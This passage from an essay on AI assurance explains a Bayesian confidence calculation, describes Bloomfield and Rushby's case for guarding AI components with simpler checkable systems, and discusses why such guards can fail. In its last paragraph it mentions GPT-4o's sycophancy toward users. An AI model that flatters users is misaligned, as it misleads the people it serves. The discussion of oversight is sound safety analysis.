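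p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

If examining the design has made engineers 90 per cent sure that it has no serious fault, the probability of operating without a failure never falls below 90 per cent, however many trips are made. Success at each stage then justifies a further expansion. If a serious fault would cause one failure in 100,000 trips on average, 300,000 trips without a failure raise the engineers' confidence that there is no such fault from 90 to about 99.4 per cent. If it would cause one failure in ten million trips, the same record raises their confidence only to 90.3 per cent.

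This reasoning is weaker for a trained network because the initial 90 per cent has to come from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that software updates weaken inferences from past use. They would rather put little trust in the AI component and surround it with "guards", simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers should aim for the "safe use of AI" and not for "safe AI".

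A guard works best when engineers can define the danger precisely. A conventional program can stop a robot arm from leaving a marked area, whatever commands the AI component sends. A guard in a driverless car has to locate pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. If the guard and the driving system were trained on the same kinds of example, both may miss the same person. Guarding a chatbot is harder still, because no simple program can distinguish flattery from deserved praise. A guard against GPT-4o's sycophancy would probably have been another language model, perhaps one that users had also trained to be agreeable.
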